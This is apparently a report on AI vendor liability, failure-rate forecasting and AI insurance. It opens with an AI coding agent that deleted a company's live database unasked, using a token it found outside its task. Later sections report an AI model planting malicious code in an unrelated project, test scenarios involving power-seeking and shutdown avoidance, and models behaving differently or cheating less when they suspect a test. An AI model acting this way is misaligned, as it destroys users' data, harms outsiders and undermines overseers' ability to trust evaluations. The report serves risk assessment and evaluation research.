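The contract is weak evidence of what a private company could negotiate, since many of the changes follow from procurement law. But a very large buyer accepted the standard position on wrong answers and took on some extra duties. For example, agencies that connect their own software to the version of OpenAI's service with federal security clearance must have a person review any code the model writes before deploying it.

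## The PocketOS database deletion: why behavior goes unguaranteed

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car rental firms for managing reservations, payments and fleets. The agent was Cursor, made by the US company Anysphere and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its database storage from Railway, a cloud host. All three vendors played some part in the deletion, and their standard terms left PocketOS with almost all of the loss.

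### Nine seconds

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a storage disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The command required an API token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

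PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Railway carried out the deletion command in nine seconds without asking for confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the live database.

The deletion also erased PocketOS's backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Railway's *Backups* documentation page still includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

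On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to pick up cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane was in touch with Railway's CEO, Jake Cooper. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the data as restored "apparently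 in full".

The damage was therefore about two days of disruption and emergency work. Crane did not put a dollar figure on it. He had contacted lawyers before the data came back, but neither he nor Railway mentioned compensation when they described the recovery.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment. It also quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. A model's explanation of its own behavior is not reliable evidence of the cause. But Crane says the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with the ones PocketOS wrote for the project, so the agent probably had instructions against this kind of action.

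### What each company controlled

| | What it controlled | What the standard terms said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model developer | How the model was trained | Probably had no contract with PocketOS |
| Anysphere, the maker of Cursor | The agent's built-in instructions and approval steps | No promise about what the agent does; liability of six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
| Railway, the cloud host | What a token could do, whether a deletion could be undone, where backups were kept | 99.5% uptime for enterprise customers; no liability for lost data |
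| PocketOS, the customer | Where it kept the token, how it set up the agent, whether it kept copies elsewhere | Must make its own backups and bear the risk of commands that run automatically |

Anthropic's business terms cover the use of its API keys. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so Anthropic's customer was probably Anysphere.

Cursor's *Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to January 13, 2026, apply to any company that has not negotiated its own agreement. Under these terms, Cursor provides the service "as is" and excludes liability for lost profits. A customer who allows the agent to automatically run commands accepts all the risks, including data loss, which the terms specifically mention.

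It isn't clear from Crane's account whether PocketOS had allowed this, and the answer would matter a great deal in a dispute. By default, Cursor requires a person to approve each terminal command, according to its documentation page *Agent Security*, copied in May 2026. Someone at PocketOS may have approved the deletion or relaxed that setting, or the safeguard may have failed.

Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* may not have covered PocketOS, which could have been on a smaller plan. The agreement provides uptime credits only when a defect makes Railway's service unavailable. Railway's systems were working normally when they carried out the deletion, so measured uptime could have been 100% all weekend. The agreement also caps Railway's liability at twelve months' fees and excludes liability for data loss. Neither limit applies to gross negligence, but PocketOS would have struggled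 to prove that, partly because Railway's documentation disclosed the problem with the backups.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether users could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave users more access than they needed.

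### Why no vendor had promised better

Vendors often cannot describe a failure before it happens. The rule that the agent quoted, for example, prohibited destructive git commands, which act on a project's code and its history, but the agent sent its command to a cloud host. A contract clause copied from that rule would not have covered the deletion. Drafters can avoid this problem by defining a failure by its effect, as aviation regulators do with "total loss of hydraulic power". "The agent deletes live data without being asked" would have covered PocketOS, and an outsider could have checked it against Railway's logs. Card networks likewise agreed on what counts as fraud before anyone sold a guarantee against it. Failure is harder to define when an agent gives bad advice or writes poor code, because people can disagree about whether it failed.

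The customer's choices make a guarantee harder to price. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access, and that Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Both sides have a point. Suppose an agent deletes live data once per 1,000 years of use at companies that leave powerful tokens where the agent can find them, and once per 100,000 years at companies that don't. A vendor that charged everyone the same price would attract careless customers and give them less reason to be careful.

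Fraud-screening vendors solve this problem by guaranteeing only their own decisions. Anysphere could similarly cover only customers who leave its approval steps on. That would exclude many of the customers most at risk, since people use agents partly to avoid approving every command.

Another difficulty is that the product changes during the contract. Cursor's terms let Anysphere change or remove any feature without notice. According to *LLM safety and controls*, Cursor has by default, since version 3.6, run many commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off area, and let a second AI model allow or block most of the rest. This may be safer than relying on a tired programmer to read each command, but a failure rate measured under the old default is little help in predicting the rate under the new one.

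A newer model may not remove the problem either. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

Riskified also retrains its models during its contracts and still pays for their mistakes. It can do this because it controls the changes and soon sees the results. Anysphere controls Cursor but not Claude, so a guarantee from Anysphere would partly cover another company's product.

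The size of the loss matters less than it first appears. Suppose a company pays $200 a month for a coding agent and would lose $300,000 if its data were gone for good. Under Cursor's terms, it could recover at most $1,200. But Riskified's payouts also dwarf its fees, and it can afford them because they are rare. The cost of full cover depends on how often the agent fails:

| Customers who lose their data each year | Cost of full cover per customer per year | Share of the $2,400 annual fee |
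|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $300 | 12.5% |
| 1 in 100 | $3,000 | 125% |

At the first rate, Anysphere could include the cover for free. At the last, nobody would buy it. (The vendor would also need capital in case one bad update hit many customers at once.)

Buyers have little idea which rate is right. Cursor's terms let Anysphere collect logs of how customers use the tool, while customers have to rely on anecdotes. Crane listed several, including one from December 2025 in which a Cursor team member acknowledged a "critical bug" after an agent kept running commands despite an instruction to run nothing. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Such reports show that agents sometimes delete things they shouldn't, but nobody can calculate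 a rate from them without knowing how many sessions went well.

Cursor's terms also forbid customers from sharing benchmark results without everything needed to repeat the test. That is a sensible standard for research, but it would stop a company from sharing results from tests on its own private code.

In Grossman's model, a seller that knows its product is safe offers a warranty to prove it, so a seller's better information should not by itself prevent guarantees. Anysphere's and Anthropic's standard terms include no such warranty, which suggests that the companies don't trust their own estimates enough to offer one, or that failures depend too much on the customer. Rare failure rates are hard to measure even with full access to the logs. In card fraud, banks report the failures to both sides, and in aviation, regulators require evidence from the manufacturer before it can sell an aircraft.

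Buyers may also accept these terms because few models are as capable, though scarcity explains high prices better than it explains missing guarantees. Crane stressed that PocketOS was using the best model it could buy, and after the deletion he told ABC News he would still use AI every day, saying "I think you'd be stupid not to." But if a customer would pay $500 a year for cover that costs $300 to provide, a vendor with market power could sell it and keep most of the difference. Airlines could choose between only two engine makers for the A320neo, and Pratt & Whitney still compensated them for grounded jets. Airlines are large, expert buyers, but the US government is larger, and OpenAI did not promise it accuracy.

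The unknown failure rate and the divided control therefore seem to explain most of the gap in this case. Better wording alone would not have persuaded Anysphere to insure a database when it could not see how PocketOS stored its tokens or change Railway's delete command.

### When paying for uptime backfires

A guarantee of uptime alone could make behavior worse. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a worker with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, for instance, gives them a reason to spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or creative thinking. When tasks compete for the same time and attention in this way, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary than to reward the measured task.

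To see how this could apply to software, suppose a vendor has 100 engineer-days to divide between uptime (*u*) and safe behavior (*s*). The work has diminishing returns, and its value to the customer, in thousands of dollars, is:

10√*u* + 10√*s*

If the vendor's reputation depends equally on uptime and safe behavior, the vendor spends 50 days on each and the customer gets about $141,000 of value. If an SLA then doubles the vendor's reward for uptime, the vendor does best by spending 80 days on uptime and 20 on safe behavior. The service is up more often, but the customer gets only about $134,000 of value, which is $7,000 less than before.

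The harm disappears if the vendor hires extra engineers for the uptime work, or if the same work improves both uptime and behavior. Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing the jobs so that the people rewarded for measurable results are not responsible for the rest.

Railway's enterprise terms fit the pattern, since they reward uptime but not the ability to undo a mistake. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, while the older route that the agent used had no such delay. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because Cooper said that Railway was already developing the improvements it discussed with Crane. Credits of 10% also probably have little effect on what engineers work on, so they probably do little harm, though they may do little good either.

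Providers could also guarantee more of what can be measured, such as recovery time. Crane called for published SLAs on recovery, and a promise to restore deleted data within four hours would be about as easy to check as uptime. It would have solved most of PocketOS's problem without anyone having to decide who was to blame. Keeping that promise might also have cost Railway little, since it needed only 30 minutes once the right people were involved.

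### What reputation achieved without a contract

Vendors can reasonably argue that they don't need a contract clause to make them behave well. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Railway recovered data that its enterprise terms would not have obliged it to recover, and changed its systems so that every customer has 48 hours to undo a deletion. A lawsuit would have taken much longer and might have produced only a small payment. Crane first urged readers to reconsider using Railway, but after the recovery he wrote that he had "always LOVED" its service. Railway therefore kept a customer, much as Klein and Leffler's theory of repeat business would predict.

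But the pressure fell mostly on Railway. Tom's Hardware noted after the recovery that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Railway could also fix its part quickly and visibly. Cursor and Anthropic could not easily have shown that the agent would guess less often in future, and customers can't reward an improvement unless they can see it.

A provider's goodwill is also less certain than a promise. Another Railway customer later posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* on the company's forum after a database command wiped the bookings and financial records of a children's science education business. The customer cited Railway's blog post about PocketOS and asked for the same help.

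The accepted answer was that Railway could not help, because the safeguards that saved PocketOS did not cover a volume that was intact but had lost its contents. That explanation may well be right, but the customer replied that the blog post "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does". If the contract had listed what Railway could recover, the customer would have known beforehand to make separate backups.

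### Who pays when nobody promised anything

When a contract promises nothing, the loss stays with whoever suffers it unless the law shifts it to someone else. American law often doesn't shift losses between businesses, because vendors' terms usually disclaim implied warranties and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses that the parties could have dealt with in a contract. A driver who lost a booking that Saturday might have had a claim against the rental firm, and the rental firm might have had one against PocketOS, depending on their contract. PocketOS's own claims would then have been subject to Anysphere's liability cap and, if it was on the enterprise terms, Railway's exclusion of liability for data loss.

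A deployer can be held liable for its chatbot's errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had misdescribed the airline's bereavement discount, and Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a business to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded the difference between the full and discounted fares, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

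After *Moffatt*, a business that skips the checks its AI vendor's terms call for will struggle to pass that duty on to a consumer or to recover the resulting cost from a vendor with terms like Cursor's.

The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts. Air Canada said its conditions protected it but never submitted the relevant text, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have worked.

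In the European Union, some disclaimers will soon have no effect. A revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date by correcting the original wording by one day. EUbusiness notes that the directive covers AI systems as well as household goods. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker cannot use a contract to limit or exclude this liability toward the injured person, so an "as is" clause or a cap of six months' fees would not defeat the claim.

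But the directive covers only some losses. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data "not used for professional purposes". Only people can claim, not companies. If a defective agent wiped a photographer's disk, the photographer could claim for lost family pictures but not for a client's wedding photos.

PocketOS would have had no claim under these rules even if it had been European and had used a model released in 2027, because it is a company and its reservation records were professional data. EU lawmakers wanted to protect individuals, and they left out professional data partly to avoid too many lawsuits. Businesses therefore have to protect themselves through contracts, insurance and their own backups.

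## Forecasting rare model failures from small tests

The price Anysphere would have to charge to cover lost databases depends on how often its agent deletes them. To agree on a price, a buyer and seller need a failure rate they both believe. Testing the agent before signing works for common failures, but rare ones take more test cases than most vendors could run and check, so researchers have tried to forecast their rate from smaller samples.

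### The rule of three

Suppose a vendor tests an agent on *n* cases, chosen at random from the kind it will handle in use, and the agent gets every one right. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely, so the vendor can rule high rates out. The usual cutoff is a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

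*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, a vendor that tests 3,000 cases without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation by one unit.

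The test is also reliable only if the seller runs it once. An agent that fails exactly as often as the limit allows has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so a seller who repeats the test in private has about an even chance of getting such a result within 14 tries. A careful buyer would want the parties to agree on the test in advance or have an outsider run it.

A test that finds no mistakes gives only a probable upper limit on the failure rate, and a vendor that prices at that limit will overcharge if the true rate is lower. In the customer-service example, cover for $5,000 mistakes cost 10 cents a query if one answer in 50,000 was wrong. A vendor that has checked 30,000 answers without finding a mistake knows only that the rate is probably below one in 10,000, and at that rate the cover would cost 50 cents a query. On 65,000 queries a month, a cautious vendor that lacked evidence for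 the lower rate would charge $26,000 a month more than the risk justified.

### Why testing fails for critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) set out the classic argument against relying on such tests for critical software. They considered a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

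Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are present from the start. Failures look random because the inputs that trigger the faults arrive at random. Engineers had therefore hoped to fix faults one at a time as they found them and use the improvement so far to predict later reliability. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix but on less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. The last fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

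Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. A second model that checks an agent's work, like an aircraft's backup channel, helps much less if the two tend to fail together, and models trained on similar data may well miss the same errors. Butler and Finelli argued that testers cannot confirm that failures are independent when failure rates are this low, because doing so takes as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly.

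Other specialists reached similar conclusions. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognizes that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

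Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. Flight controls don't qualify because they take in data many times a second. Many AI agents come closer to qualifying, since a vendor can run thousands of copies at once. At the 7.5 cents OpenAI charges for a fairly long GPT-6 Astra request in a batch, three million requests would cost $225,000. But someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which would take 50,000 hours at a minute per answer.

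### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only passes and failures loses information about near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses that information to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmful answer about once in 200 tries and a safe one the rest of the time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, which here is 0.5%. They can estimate it by repeating the query many times. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

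Most queries have a negligible probability of eliciting a failure, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest probabilities. A larger set of queries will usually include one more likely to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities tend to rise in a regular pattern as the number of queries grows, so a small sample can show the trend.

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, while the number of queries grew tenfold. The method assumes that the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase:

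| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 464 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

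ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The justification comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. For many distributions, the highest values in large samples approach one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces the straight line. The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's scores will follow that pattern, or that 1,000 queries are enough to show it, so Jones and colleagues had to check the forecasts against larger samples.

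### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, would give away information about making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each one, another model wrote 100,000 queries that tried to extract the information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer, they compared it with results on up to 500,000 simulated queries.

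The researchers also wrote roughly 100,000 sets of instructions that turned Claude 3.5 Sonnet into assistants for sales, medicine and other fields. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The table below gives the average errors as multiples. An error of 10 times means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

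| What they forecast | Error of the extreme-value method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability for a specific harmful answer | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries likely to draw out a harmful keyword | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 times | 330 times |
| Share of assistant instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 13,000 times |

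The first row partly reflects how small the probabilities were, since the forecasts missed by less than two percentage points on average. They were too low only 34% of the time, which suits a seller who would rather charge too much than risk bankruptcy. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions anywhere in them. In that test, the forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

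These are impressive results for failures that had not appeared in the test. A developer could use them to decide what to fix before release, but they are less useful for setting a price. If a vendor's forecast of the failure rate were off by a factor of 19, the true cost of the 10-cent cover could be about half a cent or $1.90.

The queries were also more uniform than those of real customers, because one model wrote all the queries for each substance from the same prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the same method to real chatbot prompts marked as toxic and forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make a model open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others.

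A small test can miss a whole kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about 100. The results on the other prompts may contain no sign of the problem, in which case no statistical method can find it from the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then trained the model to shrink the gap between the forecast and the result. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. With gentler training on the toxic prompts, the factor was 3.2. A vendor that wanted to sell guarantees might find this worthwhile, though the largest model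 they trained was small by current standards. They warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

### Finding rare failures with fewer tests

Other researchers make failures more common during the test, then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes creating an unsafe version of a model by adjusting its internal activity. Suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer in 10% of samples and the real model gives it once in 10,000. Each harmful sample then counts as a thousandth of a failure. A run of 500 samples yields about 50 harmful answers, which count as 0.05 failures in 500 samples, or one in 10,000. In contrast, 500 samples from the real model would usually contain no failures. The paper reports that the method matches ordinary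 sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The correction works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the real model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the unsafe version rarely produces one of the real model's failures, the estimate can become very unstable. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and put more of their sampling effort into unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward a failure.

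Both approaches estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt, but a buyer wants to know how often it will fail across all the prompts its customers send. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, address that problem for simple math questions. They calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% would take 10 million random samples. But failures cluster on certain inputs. On one set of questions about colored balls, 82% of a model's mistakes came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. By learning which inputs cause failures and testing those more often, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer samples.

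They could do this because they knew every possible question and its answer, which nobody does for customer service. They also left out combinations of models and questions with too few failures to measure. The rates they measured were mostly between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, so the "five nines" in the title is still a goal.

Clustering also limits what repeated tests can show. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models using 9,000 answers from each to the same 90 prompts. With so few different prompts, such a test could easily miss a kind of request that makes up 2% of real use. Even a model that passed all 9,000 could therefore fail more often than one in 3,000 times, the upper limit that the rule of three would give. The ratios between the models' failure rates also change when the definition of failure includes gibberish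 or a missing refusal.

### Customers, tricks and updates

Even a perfect test measures only one mix of inputs. A travel chatbot might get 10% of questions about pets wrong and almost everything else right. At an airline where one query in 10,000 is about pets, it would get a pet question wrong about once in 100,000 queries. At a company that rents dog-friendly cottages, where a fifth of queries are about pets, it would do so about once in 50. A vendor that tested the chatbot on the airline's queries and sold the same guarantee to both companies would lose a lot of money on the cottage company.

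Jones and colleagues did not study differences between the test and deployment queries, and they suggest using past queries or a small trial to build a representative test. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the squared forecast error in the password game more than quadrupled when the test contained only the mildest attempts to extract the password and the simulated deployment contained the stronger ones.

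The queries in Jones and colleagues' tests did not adapt to the model's answers, but people who want a model to fail change their approach, keep whatever works and share it. A trick that one user in a million would find alone can reach thousands of users in a day, and the failure rate then depends on how widely the trick has spread. Similarly, one weakness in a fraud-screening model can let through thousands of fraudulent orders.

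Updates made Cursor's failure rate hard to predict, and they also make testing expensive. If a vendor updated its agent every month and reran the $225,000 test of three million cases each time, it would spend $2.7 million a year, not including the cost of checking the answers. It could run a smaller test after minor changes, but then the buyer would have to trust the vendor's judgment about which changes were minor.

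### When a model suspects a test

AI models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and this can make them behave differently than they would in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem after one of its own security tests went wrong in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to plant malicious code in a real software project unrelated to its task. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

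*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), the institute's technical report, describes 100 simulated scenarios that tested eight models for similar behavior. Mythos 5 attempted a full attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

A buyer might take this as proof that the newer Anthropic models are safer. But they were also much more likely to recognize that the scenario was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. (Even taken at face value, a clean record over 300 runs would rule out only rates above 1%.)

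Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation, adding more and more evidence that the target was a real person. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 said more often, when asked, that an attack would harm someone, but it attacked just as often when allowed to continue the task. This is a reason for caution about the multiple-choice results of Jones and colleagues, who note that such answers might not match what a model does in more open-ended situations.

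Tests can also make models look worse than they are. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may take risks that it would avoid in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

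One newer model does seem to cheat less when told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1.

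A seller can allow for random error in the forecast by running more tests or adding a margin to the price. But if the model behaves differently in every test than it does in customer use, more tests don't help, and the seller may not know whether to raise or lower the price.

### Rates that a contract can use today

Records of real use avoid this problem if someone notices the failures, but they build up slowly. The table shows how long the customer-service business with 65,000 resolved queries a month would take to collect enough clean cases if it could check every answer.

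| Claimed failure rate | Clean cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.4 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.6 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3.8 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3,800 years |

For most AI agents, a contract can probably be based on failure rates as low as about one in 10,000 tasks. The parties would need to define failure clearly, test a random sample of the customer's cases, and sample again after each major update. At a minute per answer, checking 30,000 cases takes 500 hours, which is affordable for a large contract but not for a small shop.

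Rates near one in 100,000 are realistic where software or an outsider identifies the failures, as banks do for card fraud. Riskified's guarantee pays out on about one order in 1,000, so it doesn't need that much precision. A one-in-a-million claim would require pooled records from many customers, and a vendor would probably have replaced the model by the time it had collected them.

Pooled records can also mislead when most of them gave the model no chance to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which its models had broken into real systems, or about one in 120 million. In most of those transcripts, the model had no chance to break into anything. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached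 the internet. It found three incidents, or one in 47,000, but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A vendor could honestly quote either rate, but the second is much more relevant to a buyer whose agent works online all day.

No test or forecast available today can support a contractual failure rate of one in a billion. To prevent a disaster like the PocketOS deletion, the parties would do better to restrict what the agent can access. An engineer can confirm in an afternoon that a token lacks permission to delete a database, and that protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

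## Insurance for AI errors: Munich Re's performance cover and the AIUC-1 certificate

If a buyer and a seller can't agree on how often an AI system fails, they can bring in an insurer to cover the loss. The insurer needs evidence of the failure rate to set a premium. Munich Re, a German insurance group, uses records of a model's past predictions, while the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, uses audits and simulated attacks. Other insurers are excluding AI-related losses from their ordinary policies.

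### How Munich Re insures a promise

Munich Re launched its cover, aiSure, at the end of 2018 and had few buyers at first (Banham, 2022, *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*). Under the basic version, an AI vendor promises its customers a level of accuracy, and Munich Re covers what the vendor owes them if the model falls short. Riskified pays for its chargeback guarantee itself, but customers may not trust a smaller vendor's promise unless an insurer backs it.

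In February 2026, Mosaic, a specialist insurer based in Bermuda, began offering a version of the cover to AI vendors worldwide. It covers up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*).

The insurer first asks for records comparing the model's past predictions with actual outcomes, to judge whether the promised accuracy is realistic. The parties then write a threshold into the policy. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gave two examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. The threshold might be that a valuation model comes within 10% of a property's final sale price, or that a fraud tool catches at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

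The insurer then sets the premium. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that aiSure's price rises with the volume of use and that each guarantee has a separate limit. During the policy, the parties keep comparing predictions with outcomes. If the model misses the threshold, the insurer can pay quickly because it doesn't need a long investigation into the cause. The parametric cover that some companies buy against cloud outages works similarly.

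Mosaic's policy concerns only the accuracy of the model's outputs. Customers still need cyber insurance for outages and data breaches, and technology errors-and-omissions insurance for losses from negligent deployment.

### A premium for a loan model

MKIII sells lending software to credit unions, which are member-owned banks. Its model predicts which borrowers will default. According to Munich Re's case study, the model evaluates more than 4,000 variables per borrower, and MKIII trained it on over 5 million loan records. The aiSure insurance covers losses from prediction errors, changes in the data and shifts in borrowers' behavior.

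To see how an insurer might price such cover, suppose a credit union uses the model to make 1,000 loans, and each default costs it $10,000 after it has recovered what it can. MKIII promises no more than 40 defaults in a year. The insurer agrees to pay $10,000 for each default above 40, up to $500,000. From the model's record, it estimates three possible results:

| Result | Chance | Defaults | Payout |
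|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps its promise | 90% | 40 or fewer | $0 |
| The model misses by a little | 8% | 55 | $150,000 |
| The model misses badly | 2% | 120 | $500,000 |

The expected payout is 0.08 × $150,000 + 0.02 × $500,000, or $22,000. If the insurer needs 30% of the premium for expenses, capital and profit, it charges:

$22,000 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $31,400

That is about $31 per loan. In the worst case, the credit union loses $1.2 million. It had expected up to $400,000 of that, which it can allow for in its interest rates. The policy pays $500,000, and the credit union bears the remaining $300,000.

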